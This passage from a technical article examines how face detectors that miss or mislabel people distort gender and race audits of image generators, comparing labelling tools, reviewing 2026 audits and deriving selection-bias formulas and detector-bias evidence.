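The study measures each tool's recall, the share of clear images that it labelled, and its filter rate, the share of rejected images that it left unlabelled. An ideal tool would score 100% on both. The study also calculates a bias score for each generator by averaging the absolute value of the male-female difference score across prompts. The bias score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if each prompt gives only one gender. The human labels gave 0.752 for SDXL, 0.730 for SD3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike. The last column below shows each tool's largest deviation from these scores, as a percentage of the human score.

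| Tool | Recall | Filter rate | Gender accuracy | Largest error in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 95.45% | −8.78% (SDXL) |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.06% | 98.13% | 98.20% | +26.95% (Dreamlike) |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.20% | 45.13% | 78.28% | +13.80% (Dreamlike) |
| BLIP-2 | 63.70% | 38.32% | 96.56% | +5.85% (SDXL) |
| Face++ | 97.94% | 71.24% | 91.58% | −5.87% (Dreamlike) |
| MiVOLO | 98.90% | 14.95% | 94.01% | −2.85% (Dreamlike) |
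| FairFace | 98.44% | 71.56% | 95.80% | −5.55% (Dreamlike) |

CLIP was forced to assign a gender to every picture, including all 749 rejected images. It understated the bias of all three generators, most for SDXL, which had the most rejected images, and least for SD3, which had the fewest. Three generators aren't enough to prove a pattern, and CLIP also mislabelled some clear images, but the results are what we would expect if the forced labels were more evenly split than the real ones. CLIP's scores also put SD3 (0.701) ahead of SDXL (0.686), reversing their order under the human labels.

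CLIP-Prob, a strict confidence filter, removes images without a detected face and then every image for which CLIP's confidence in the gender is below 90%. It removed nearly all the rejected images, but also about four in five of the clear ones. It overstated the bias of every generator, by 26.95% for Dreamlike, and wrongly ranked Dreamlike as more biased than SD3.

Part of the overstatement probably comes from how few images were left. CLIP-Prob kept roughly 1,000 of the 6,000 images, or between three and four per prompt for each generator instead of 20. If a coin flip determined each person's gender, a generator's average bias score would be 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and 0.50 with three. The rest may arise because the filter is more likely to keep images of people who look typically male or female, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

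Giving CLIP a way to abstain didn't solve the problem either. CLIP-Uncertain removes pictures that look more like an object than a person, then offers "a person with an uncertain gender" as a third answer. It still labelled more than half of the rejected images, left a third of the clear ones unlabelled, and labelled only 37% of the women correctly. So the earlier advice to let a labeller answer "unclear" works only if the labeller gives that answer for the right images. BLIP-2 answered for 64% of the clear images and 62% of the rejected ones, so whether it answered had almost nothing to do with whether a person could read the picture.

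MiVOLO's results complicate the case against forced labels. It crops the image to a person rather than a face, and it labelled about 85% of the rejected images. Yet on average its bias scores were the closest of the seven to the human ones, seemingly because its mistakes partly cancelled out. For individual SDXL prompts, the male-female difference it reported was off by 0.158 on average, compared with 0.092 for FairFace. An auditor who wants one score per generator could tolerate these errors more easily than one who wants results for a specific occupation, such as nursing.

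### How many readable images FairFace lost

Dropping the images that FairFace couldn't label seems to distort the audit little, at least for prompts like these. FairFace left about 618 of the 6,000 images unlabelled, and the annotators had also rejected about 536 of those. The other 82 or so were clear to the annotators, but even if all of them had shown women, losing them would have raised the male share of clear images only from 72.6% to 73.7%. (The study gives FairFace's recall as 97.37% in one place and 98.44% in another, but only the higher figure is consistent with the study's other results.)

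Most of FairFace's remaining error therefore probably comes from wrong labels. It labelled 98.69% of the men correctly but only 88.26% of the women. Mistaking women for men makes a prompt that mostly produces men look more skewed and one that mostly produces women look more balanced. Consistent with this, FairFace overstated the bias of SDXL, which produced few women, by 1.46% and understated that of Dreamlike, which produced many, by 5.55%.

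Based on these results, the research team built an improved tool called CLIP-Enhance:

1. FairFace's dlib detector removes images without a clear face.
2. YOLOv8, an object detector, draws a box around each person, and the tool removes the image if the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest.
3. The tool crops the image to the main person.
4. CLIP labels the crop as male or female.

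CLIP-Enhance had a recall of 97.54%, a filter rate of 82.91% and an accuracy of 97.13%, and its bias scores differed from the human ones by 0.47% to 1.23%. It clearly improved on every tool in the table. However, the team designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on these 6,000 images and tested it on the same images, so it may do worse on new ones.

A more basic limitation of the comparison is that the human bias scores also leave out the 749 rejected images. A tool does well in this study if it drops the same images as the annotators, so the study can't show how dropping them affects the bias scores. The rules excluded images with several people, so the rejected group includes pictures of two women whose gender any viewer could tell. It also includes people seen from behind, and other viewers might have been willing to judge the gender of some of them. The team holds that an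 evaluation of gender bias should exclude all such images. That is defensible for an audit of single, clearly visible people, but an audit of everyone a generator depicts would first need someone to label each person in the 749 images.

### Why high accuracy doesn't validate an audit

The classifier accuracy that auditors often cite to support their results describes only the images that the tool labelled. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, CLIP-Prob had the highest accuracy of the tools tested but also the largest error in its bias score.

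The team calculated each tool's accuracy from only the clear images that the tool had labelled. CLIP's 95.45% covers all 5,251 clear images, while CLIP-Prob's 98.20% covers about 1,000 that were easy enough to pass its filter, so the higher score doesn't show that CLIP-Prob would be more accurate on the same images.

Face++, a commercial service, couldn't make any predictions for the SD3 images, a third of the set, yet its reported recall is 97.94%. That figure fits the study's other results only if it leaves out the SD3 images. If the clear SD3 images counted as failures, Face++'s recall would be about 63%.

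In the nurse example, a classifier that labels all 80 detected faces correctly has 100% accuracy, but the audit still reports 90% women when the correct figure is 84%. Because accuracy is measured only on detected faces, it would still be 100% if the detector had missed every man.

Statistical corrections based on accuracy also fail to account for people who never got a label. Lafargue and colleagues designed a test for bias that allows for classifier error. To test for equal numbers of men and women, for example, they randomly replace a share of the automatic labels, equal to the classifier's error rate, with draws from a 50:50 distribution. This sensible precaution makes them less likely to mistake classifier error for bias.

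To validate the whole pipeline, an auditor has to draw the test sample before any filtering. People should label a random selection of all the generated images, recording everyone they see and using "nobody" or "can't tell" where necessary. Comparing their totals with the pipeline's would reveal missed people, forced labels and wrong faces, as well as ordinary classification errors.

### What three audits from 2026 report

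Recent audits differ widely in what they disclose about undetected faces. Here is how three from 2026 compare, beginning with Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, and Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*:

| Audit | Images | Treatment of images without a detected face | Reported number of such images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | 8,100 | DeepFace labels them anyway | 0 |
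| Balestrio | 3,200 | Drop | 0 |
| Klassert and colleagues | 21,140 | Drop | No number in the main text |

The two zeros are not equally convincing. Balestrio used prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" with two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestrio's rule was to keep only images with a clearly detectable face and to use the largest face if there were several. The detector, RetinaFace, found a face in all 3,200 images, which Balestrio attributes to the word "photorealistic".

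The absence of failures is plausible, because a generator is unlikely to draw a mask or a crowd when the prompt asks for a person with no job or setting. A second program also had to locate facial landmarks so that Balestrio could measure skin tone, and the results cover all 3,200 images. With no failures in 3,200 attempts, the true failure rate for these prompts is very likely below 0.1%. Lost faces therefore can't explain the main finding, that 93.7% of Gemini's people looked like women and 70.6% of GPT's looked like men. But we can infer little from this about how often detection would fail for prompts about welders or surgeons.

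Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, including surgeon, firefighter and mechanic, using five prompt wordings such as "a professional photograph of a surgeon at work". They also generated 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. They ran DeepFace with "enforce_detection" off and state that it detected faces in all 8,100 images.

Gupta and Brown don't say how they established this. With that setting off, a complete set of labels doesn't show that the tool found a face in every image. Two of their generators, SDXL and SD3, are among the three for which FairFace's detector found no usable face in about 10% of the images in the seven-tool comparison. The prompts were different, so the rate could be lower here, but a rate of zero would be surprising. They also warn that face detection may work differently on their 512-pixel Stable Diffusion images than on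 the 1,024-pixel ones from GPT-image-1.

Their validation doesn't show whether any labels were forced. One author labelled 50 randomly chosen images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, or 96%. Drawing the sample from all the images was the right approach, because it could in principle have caught forced labels. But they don't say whether any of the 50 lacked a visible face or whether the reviewer could answer "unclear". The sample was also small. If 2% of all the images had no readable face, there would be about a 36% chance that the sample included none of them.

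Their main result would hold even if a fair number of labels were forced. They report that 76.4% of the Stable Diffusion images showed men. If a tenth of those images had no readable face and DeepFace had called all of them men, the male share among the rest would still be about 74%. Their more striking claim, that men appeared in 57.6% of the images for occupations that women have historically dominated, such as librarian and social worker, is less robust. With a tenth of the labels forced to "man", the male share among the readable images would be 53%, and the male majority would disappear if the forced fraction reached about 15%. That scenario is extreme, and saving DeepFace's face boxes would have been enough to rule it out. Forced labels could just as well have hidden some of the male skew.

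Klassert and colleagues don't say in their main text how many images they dropped, from which generators or for which prompts. One possible explanation for their suspiciously round total is that they replaced the dropped images, in which case the total would look complete however many faces the detector had missed. The number of dropped images matters more for some prompts than for others. The detector should rarely miss the face in a close-up of one accountant, but 302 of the 1,057 prompts asked for the faces of a group, and a group picture can pass a filter for missing faces even if the detector finds only one face.

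## When lost images distort a demographic estimate and when they do not

Lost images distort an audit's percentages when the detector finds one group's faces more often than another's, even if few images are lost. If it finds every group's faces at the same rate, the audit can lose many images and still report the right percentages. In the nurse example, the detector found 72 of the 74 women (97%) but only eight of the 14 men (57%), which raised the share of women from a true 84% to a reported 90%.

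### The odds formula

Let $p$ be a group's true share of the people that an audit is meant to describe. Let $d_1$ be the detection rate for that group and $d_0$ the rate for everyone else. Among $N$ people, the group has $Np$ members, and the detector finds $Npd_1$ of them. It also finds $N(1-p)d_0$ of the others. The number $N$ cancels, so the group's share of the detected faces is

$$s = \frac{p\,d_1}{p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_0}$$

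This is the detected-only estimate. The relationship is simpler in odds, meaning the number of group members for each non-member. Dividing $s$ by $1-s$ gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d_1}{d_0}$$

The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. There were 74 female nurses and 14 male ones, or 5.3 women per man. The detection rate for women was 1.7 times the rate for men, so the observed odds were 5.3 times 1.7, or 9 women per man, which is 90% women.

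Here is what the formula gives in four made-up cases:

| True share | Detection rate, group | Detection rate, others | People lost overall | Detected-only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 10% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 16% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 3.6% |

The audit that loses 40% of the people has a smaller sample but an undistorted estimate, while the audit that loses only 3.4% understates a minority's share by more than a quarter. Detection rates affect the estimate only through their ratio, so rates of 0.90 and 0.60 cause the same error as rates of 0.60 and 0.40.

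A modest difference between two groups' detection rates causes only a modest error in their estimated shares. If the ratio of the higher rate to the lower is $r$, the error can't exceed $(\sqrt{r}-1)/(\sqrt{r}+1)$, whatever the true share. This limit is 2.4 percentage points for a ratio of 1.1, 5.6 points for 1.25 and 17.2 points for 2. Suppose an audit finds that 90% of a generator's engineers are men, and the detector finds men 1.1 times as often as women. The true share is then 89%, which wouldn't change the audit's conclusion.

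When a group's faces are detected less often than others, the relative error in its estimated share is largest if the group is small. The detected-only estimate equals the true share multiplied by $d_1/d$, where $d_1$ is the group's detection rate and $d$ is the overall rate. If the group is small, nearly everyone else belongs to the comparison group, so $d$ is close to that group's rate, $d_0$, and the multiplier is close to $d_1/d_0$. With $d_1 = 0.70$ and $d_0 = 0.98$, the estimate is 72% of the true share for a 5% group, 83% for a 50% group, and 98% for a 95% group. Even if the generator matched a 5% benchmark exactly, an auditor using this estimate would report that it under-represents the group.

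The same rule covers audits with more than two groups. Each group's reported share equals its true share times its detection rate, divided by the overall detection rate, so missing faces from one group inflates the reported shares of all the others. Suppose a generator draws four race groups equally often, and the detector finds 70% of the faces in one group and 98% in the other three. The audit will report 19.2% for the first group and 26.9% for each of the others. The total variation distance from equal shares will be 0.058, when the correct value is zero.

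Wildlife biologists face this problem when they estimate a population's sex ratio from trapped animals. If males are twice as likely as females to enter a trap, a population with equal numbers of each will appear to have two males for every female. In *Correcting for unequal catchability in sex ratio and population size estimates*, McKnight and Ligon (2017) simulated populations with unequal capture rates. They got more accurate sex ratios by estimating the numbers of males and females separately than by treating all animals as one population.

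### The error as a covariance

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a more general version while studying large datasets that nobody had sampled at random. Let $G$ be 1 for a member of the group and 0 for anyone else, and let $D$ be 1 if the detector finds the person's face and 0 if it doesn't. The detected-only estimate is the average of $GD$ divided by the average of $D$. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed, its error is

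$$s - p = \frac{E(GD)}{E(D)} - E(G) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,D)}{E(D)}$$

The covariance measures how far membership of the group and detection go together. It is positive if the detector favours the group, negative if it disfavours the group and zero if the two are unrelated. For a group that people either belong to or don't, the covariance is $p(1-p)(d_1-d_0)$, which gives

$$s - p = \frac{p(1-p)(d_1-d_0)}{d}$$

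In the first row of the table, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.90, or 2.8 points. The formula is a rearrangement of the odds formula, so it holds exactly for any set of images, regardless of why the detector missed some of them, as long as the recorded labels are correct.

Meng also splits the error into three factors: the correlation between $G$ and $D$, the square root of the number lost divided by the number found, and the standard deviation of $G$. For the same row, the factors are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 2.8 points again. An auditor can calculate the second factor by counting and estimate the third from the labels, but can't estimate the correlation from the detected faces alone, because $D$ equals 1 for all of them. Pollsters usually can't question the people who refused to answer, but auditors normally still have the images in which the detector found nothing and can look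 at them.

Survey statisticians calculate the same error by multiplying the share of people lost by the difference between those found and those lost. The detector lost eight of the 88 nurses, or 9.1%. Women were 90% of the nurses it found and 25% of those it lost, a difference of 65 points, so the error is 9.1% of 65, or 5.9 points.

The percentage of lost images therefore limits the error but doesn't determine it. Surveys show the same pattern. Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialised studies and found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias, according to a chapter on nonresponse published by the US National Academies.

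Finding more faces can make an estimate worse. Suppose a detector finds 80% of both women and men in a balanced set of images, and an update raises the rate for women to 98%. The audit now misses 11% of the people instead of 20%, but its estimate of the share of women rises from a correct 50% to 55%. *Science and survey management*, an article published by Statistics Canada, warns of the same problem in fieldwork, where interviewers who concentrate on the people who are easiest to reach may add respondents who resemble those they already have. It reports that most later projects concentrated on the hardest cases instead.

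### Three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made some of the data go missing. Statisticians now usually sort missing data into three kinds based on his work. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section, explains them with a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading, and each has a counterpart in an image audit:

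- **Missing completely at random.** Every case has the same probability of being missing, as when the scale's batteries run out. In an audit, a faulty disk might corrupt one image file in twenty, whatever the image shows.
- **Missing at random.** The probability of being missing is the same within groups that the recorded data define. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but someone has noted the surface each time. In an audit, the detector might miss 40% of the faces for one prompt and none for another, but miss men and women equally often within each prompt.
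- **Missing not at random.** The probability of being missing depends on the unseen value itself, even after the analyst allows for everything recorded. The scale might fail more often for heavy objects. In an audit, a generator might draw closed masks on many of its male welders and none of its female ones, while the auditor records only the prompt.

Let $X$ be what the auditor has recorded for every image. In the first case, the probability of detection is constant. In the second, it depends only on $X$. In the third, it depends on the group $G$ even among images with the same $X$.

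Data that are "missing at random" can give badly wrong totals unless the analysis takes $X$ into account, so the name sounds misleadingly harmless. For conclusions that rest on how estimates would vary from sample to sample, Rubin required a second condition, that the observed data be "observed at random". Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's paper didn't mention "missing completely at random", and that one version of this later term combines his two conditions.

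The category also depends on what the auditor records. If the auditor notes whether each welder's mask is open or closed, and the detector finds men's and women's faces at the same rate for a given mask position, the welders' missing labels become missing at random. This may not help much, though. If the detector never finds a face behind a closed mask, the auditor has no labelled welders with closed masks from which to estimate that group's gender mix.

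Seaman and colleagues describe another ambiguity, which matters when an audit loses no faces. Some statisticians apply "missing at random" only to the gaps that occurred, while others apply it to every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print about a dataset with no gaps. Heitjan called it missing at random because nothing was missing, but Diggle objected because the chance of seeing a value depended on the value. Balestrio's audit also lost no faces. Its data are missing at random in Heitjan's sense, but in Diggle's sense only if RetinaFace, when it did fail, would miss men and women equally often.

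### How pooling prompts creates an error

An auditor can get every prompt right and still get the total wrong. Suppose prompt A gives 90% men and the detector finds 60% of the faces, while prompt B gives 30% men and the detector finds them all. Within each prompt, it finds men and women equally often. The auditor generates 1,000 images for each, with one person per image:

| | Men generated | Women generated | Men detected | Women detected | Male share, true | Male share, detected |
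|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 900 | 100 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Prompt B | 300 | 700 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 1,200 | 800 | 840 | 760 | 60% | 52.5% |

The pooled figure is 7.5 points too low because prompt A, which produced most of the men, lost 400 faces and so has less weight in the pool. Across both prompts, the detector found 70% of the men and 95% of the women, although within each prompt it found both at the same rate. The odds formula also works for the total. The true odds are 1.5 men per woman, and multiplying them by the ratio of detection rates, 0.70/0.95, gives 1.1, or 52.5% men.

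The labels here are missing at random, because detection depends only on the prompt. The auditor can recover the correct overall male share by calculating the share for each prompt and averaging the two, which gives 60%. Averaging wouldn't have corrected the earlier welder example, because the masks there hid only men, so the figure for the welders was wrong before pooling.

Pooling can also hide errors. Suppose prompts for two jobs each give equal numbers of men and women. For one, the detector finds 80% of the men and all of the women, and for the other it does the reverse. The pooled share of men is correct at 50%. But the audit reports 44% men for the first prompt and 56% for the second, so a generator with no gender skew appears to favour women in one job and men in the other. An auditor who checked only the overall detection rates for men and women would find 90% for both and miss the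 error.

Detection rates vary between prompts in practice. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of whether image generators have memorised particular people, used prompts containing real names and altered versions of them. One of dlib's detectors failed on fewer than 1.8% of the generated images in general, but on 5.6–6.6% of those that the SDXL generators produced for altered names. For the Flux generators, the failure rate for altered names was at most 1.7%. *NAMESAKES* attributes the failures to fictional and obscure names more often producing images that look less like faces.

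The researchers excluded a name from all analyses if the detector failed on any of its images. This made sense because their software returned a black square for each failure, and a name with only black squares would have looked perfectly memorised. But the rule is risky in a demographic audit because it turns a small loss of images into a large loss of prompts. If 1% of images fail independently and each prompt has 20 images, about 18% of prompts will contain at least one failure. The lost prompts would probably include many of those that produce masks, helmets and distant figures.

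### From the prompt to an undetected face

The prompt influences whom the generator draws, and also the person's pose, clothing and size in the frame and the drawing style of the image. These features, and possibly the person's group, then affect whether the detector finds the face. A link between group and detection can arise at several points along this chain:

- The detector may work less well on one group's faces, even when the pose and lighting are the same. The next section examines the evidence for this.
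- The generator may draw the groups differently for the same prompt, for example by giving closed masks only to male welders.
- The prompt may affect both who appears and how visible they are, as prompts A and B did.

Analysing each prompt separately removes the last of these links but leaves the other two.

A detector that treats groups identically can therefore still cause selection bias. In the earlier welder example, only men wore closed masks. A detector that found every uncovered face and no covered one would perform equally well on men and women in a test on ordinary portraits, but it would find all 20 female welders and only 30 of the 80 male ones.

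A group's detection rate is an average over all the ways in which the generator draws that group:

$$d_g = \sum_v P(v \mid g)\, d_{g,v}$$

Here $v$ is a way of appearing, such as with a closed mask or in profile, $P(v \mid g)$ is how often the generator draws group $g$ that way, and $d_{g,v}$ is the detection rate for such images. Testing the detector on matched portraits compares only $d_{g,v}$ between groups, but an audit's error depends on the whole sum, including how often the generator draws each group in each way. Differences in the two terms can offset each other. For example, if a detector is generally worse at finding women's faces but the generator draws women in closer portraits, the overall detection rates may be equal.

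A prompt can hide faces by changing people's poses, as one recent audit shows. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) measured the demographics of 56,000 faces from eight generators under seven emotion conditions, with 1,000 faces for each combination. It used the dlib detector that comes with FairFace, and the researchers discarded and replaced any image in which the detector found no face. Prompts for fear had the highest rejection rates because several generators often drew people covering their faces with both hands. The detector also rejected cartoons and other non-photorealistic images, so the results would miss a group that a generator tended to draw as cartoons.

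The researchers report the rejection rate for each generator and emotion, so readers can see where losses are largest. But readers can't tell from those rates alone whether the hidden people were more often women or men. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of women and men for both fear and happiness. If 30% of the frightened women and 10% of the frightened men hide their faces, the audit would report 44% women for fear. If nobody hides their face when happy, it would report 50% women for happiness, and readers might wrongly conclude that the emotion had changed whom the generator draws.

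Losing faces can also create an association between two attributes. In epidemiology, *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces many apparently different forms of selection bias to a single causal structure. Roughly, two variables both affect whether a case enters the data, or share causes with things that do, and the analysis includes only the cases that entered. Suppose a generator draws 250 younger women, 250 older women, 250 younger men and 250 older men. If the detector misses 40% of the older women and 10% of everyone else, the audit will contain 225 younger women and 150 older ones. In the audit, 40% of women and 50% of men will look older, so the generator will wrongly appear to favor youth more in women than in men.

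### Wrong labels and chance

Meng's formula covers only selection bias, the error that arises from which faces are counted. It does not cover misclassification, where the classifier assigns a counted face to the wrong group.

In *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), automated results differed from human annotation mainly because DeepFace misclassified faces. It had trouble classifying race in greyscale images and underestimated people's ages, especially men's. These faces were all in the sample, so a detector that found every face would not have corrected their labels.

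The two errors also behave differently at the extremes. If a classifier recognises a fraction $a_1$ of the women and $a_0$ of the men, it reports a female share of

$$p\,a_1 + (1-p)(1-a_0)$$

With FairFace's accuracy in the seven-tool comparison (88.26% for women and 98.69% for men), a classifier would label 44.8% of the faces in a balanced set as women, and 1.3% of the faces in a set with no women. Selection, by contrast, multiplies a group's odds, so it can't change a share of 0% or 100%, provided that the detector finds at least one face.

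Detection and classification errors can partly cancel. If the detector finds 95% of the women and 85% of the men in a balanced set, the detected faces are 52.8% female. With the same FairFace accuracy, the audit's estimate would be 47.2% female. An auditor who then fixed only the detector would get 44.8%, which is further from the true 50%.

Lowering the detector's threshold may also exchange selection bias for classification error, because it brings in more difficult faces, which the classifier may misread. The 2024 framework considered using the confidence of YOLOv8's "person" detections to judge image quality, but found that YOLOv8 identified a generated face as a person with high confidence even when the face was deformed. Such a detector would miss almost no one, but detecting a deformed face doesn't make its age or gender easier to read.

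Sampling noise, the chance variation between one batch of images and the next, shrinks as an audit grows. Selection bias doesn't, because every new batch passes through the same detector. The table below assumes that a generator draws exactly 50% women, and that the detector finds 95% of them and 85% of the men:

| Detected faces | Expected estimate | 95% margin of sampling error | Chance that the interval contains 50% |
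|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.8% | ±9.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 52.8% | ±3.1 points | 58% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | ±1.0 point | Below 0.1% |

With 100 faces, the margin of error is usually wide enough to cover the bias from undetected faces. Increasing the sample to 10,000 narrows the margin but doesn't reduce the bias, so the audit gives a precise but wrong estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

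A bootstrap interval has the same limitation. To calculate one, researchers draw many random samples from their data and see how much the result varies. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that almost all of its intervals for total variation distance and a similar measure were less than 0.03 wide, and takes this as confirmation that 1,000 faces per combination were enough to detect biases of the size it reports. That is reasonable as far as chance is concerned, but the resampling drew only on detected faces, so it couldn't reflect the people whose hands covered their faces. In the invented example with 44% women for fear, selection alone produces a distance of 0.06 from equal shares, more than twice the width of almost all those intervals.

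One of Meng's examples is the 2016 US presidential election. He supposed that all the polls together had reached about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, and that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. He used a large election survey to estimate the correlation between supporting Trump and responding at about −0.005. With that correlation, the 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 people.

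Audits are less fragile than this because a detector usually finds most of the people, while the polls reached only one voter in a hundred. With 90% of faces detected and a balanced set of images, a correlation of 0.005 between group and detection would shift the estimate by less than 0.1 points. But the correlation can be much stronger. Detection rates of 0.95 for one group and 0.85 for the other imply a correlation of 0.17. An audit with those rates can never be more accurate, on average, than a random sample of 324 images with every person labelled correctly, however many images the audit includes.

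## Whether face detectors miss some demographic groups more often

In most published tests, face detectors miss men somewhat more often than women. Results for skin tone and race vary more. Some detectors miss dark-skinned people more often, while others find nearly everyone in clear photographs.

Part of any difference in detection rates between groups may come from the pictures, for example if the men in a photo collection wear more hats and stand further from the camera than the women. The ideal test would use pairs of images that differ only in the person's apparent group. Ordinary photographs rarely come in such pairs, so researchers balance the groups, damage every photo in the same way, or generate the faces.

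### What counts as a missed face

The simplest measure is the share of single-person images for which the detector returns no face. This is close to what happens in an audit, but it counts an image as a success even if the detector misses the face and marks another object, such as a wall clock.

A stricter test compares the detector's box with one drawn by hand. The usual criterion is intersection over union, the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Suppose an annotator draws a box of 100 by 120 pixels around a head, and the detector draws a box of 75 by 90 pixels inside it, around the face alone. The ratio is 6,750/12,000, or 0.56, so the face counts as detected at a threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.6. In an audit, the classifier would receive a usable crop either way.

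Researchers can also compare a detector's output on a picture with its output on a damaged copy. This requires no hand-drawn boxes around faces, but it measures how much the damage changes the output rather than how many faces the detector misses.

### Damaged photographs

The largest tests use this last method. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and made 75 damaged versions of each, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, noise and snow) at five levels of severity. In May 2021 they sent all five million images to the face detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They recorded an error whenever a service detected a different number of faces in the damaged photo than in the clean one.

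Here are the average error rates across the three services. Casual Conversations consists of video frames of actors who stated their own age and gender. Raters judged the actors' skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

| Dataset | Comparison | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | Lighter / darker skin | 8.5% / 9.7% |
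| Casual Conversations | Women / men | 8.9% / 9.6% |
| Adience | Women / men | 18.8% / 19.8% |
| MIAP | Women / men | 13.7% / 15.4% |
| UTKFace | Women / men | About 9.0% for both |
| Casual Conversations | Bright / dim lighting | 7.8% / 12.5% |

The overall skin-type gap is only 1.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the gap between bright and dim lighting. In relative terms, darker-skinned people had about 15% more errors than lighter-skinned people. Among men aged 19–45, there were 27 errors for darker skin for every 20 for lighter skin. The skin-type gap was smaller in dim light, where the odds of an error were 3% higher for darker skin, compared with 9% higher in bright light.

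Errors were more common for older people in every dataset and with every service. In Adience, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest.

Face detectors made more errors on people whose gender annotators couldn't judge than on either men or women. In MIAP, a collection of everyday scenes, the error rate for this group was 19.3%. Dooley and colleagues suggest that these people's faces may have been hidden or small.

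All of these figures measure robustness, which is how little a service's output changes when the image is damaged. If a service misses a face in both the clean and the damaged photo, the face count doesn't change and the study records no error, so a detector that never found dark-skinned faces could get a perfect robustness score for those faces.

The measure can even rank the groups in the wrong order. Suppose a detector finds all of 100 women in clean photos but only 80 of 100 men. In noisy versions of the same photos, it loses 10 of the women and 4 of the men it had found. The study would report an error rate of 10% for women and 4% for men, even though the detector misses 10 women and 24 men in the noisy photos.

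The researchers compared each damaged photo with its own clean version for two reasons. The comparison isolates the effect of the damage, and few datasets have both hand-drawn face boxes and demographic labels, as Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*

The 2021 study reports that errors on clean images were far below 1%, though most of its photos had no hand-drawn boxes to check against. If that is right, the services' gaps between groups on clean photos were tiny. If two groups are the same size and the overall miss rate is 1%, at worst the detector misses 2% of one group's faces and none of the other's. An audit would then report 49.5% for a group whose true share is 50%.

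Image damage affected gender labels more than face detection. Amazon's service assigned the wrong gender to 9.1% of the clean Casual Conversations frames and 21.6% of the damaged ones.

The later *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. It replaced the face count with a measure of how closely the boxes in the damaged photo match those in the clean one. The gaps were in the same direction, with worse results for people who were older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned or dimly lit. The commercial services' gaps were generally no smaller than those of the academic detectors. The study merges the two earlier papers and uses the same photographs, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be.

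### Ordinary photographs

In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) measured how often detectors missed faces in undamaged photos. They collected 1,200 images from the web for a dataset called F2LA, drew a box around each of the 1,774 faces by hand, and labelled each face for gender, skin tone, age, lighting and other attributes. They tested four detectors on 200 of the images, which contained 288 faces.

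The table gives their detection rates at a minimum box overlap of 0.5. The percentages fit a test set of 117 women and 169 men, so the number of missed faces can be calculated.

| Detector | Women detected | Men detected | Women missed | Men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 85.5% | 72.8% | 17 | 46 |
| BlazeFace | 70.9% | 62.1% | 34 | 64 |
| DSFD | 99.1% | 93.5% | 1 | 11 |
| RetinaFace | 90.6% | 85.8% | 11 | 24 |

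All four detectors did worse on men, but the test set is small. MTCNN's gap was 12.7 points, with a margin of sampling error of about nine points. RetinaFace's gap was 4.8 points, with a margin of about 7.5, so chance alone could explain it. The true margins are probably wider, since faces in the same photo share lighting and background.

When Mittal and colleagues looked at the output of DSFD and RetinaFace, they found that both had detected some of the "missed" men well. The annotators had drawn looser boxes than the detectors, so the overlap was too low for these faces to count as detected. This matters most for small faces, and the researchers give the example of a picture of men with small faces, which they say severely lowered the overall score for men. They also warn that face size, lighting, pose and the use of black-and-white photos may produce differences that look like gender bias.

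For skin tone, they report a "disparity" of 8.44% for MTCNN at an overlap of 0.6. This is the standard deviation of the detection rates across the skin-tone groups, so it measures how much the rates vary but doesn't identify which groups' faces MTCNN misses more often. It is also smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest rates. With two groups, for instance, it is exactly half the gap.

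The researchers then fine-tuned MTCNN by training part of it further on F2LA's other 1,000 images. The skin-tone disparity fell to 6.54% when they used all these images and to 5.60% when they used a subset balanced by skin tone. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came with extra training on similar photos, without any balancing.

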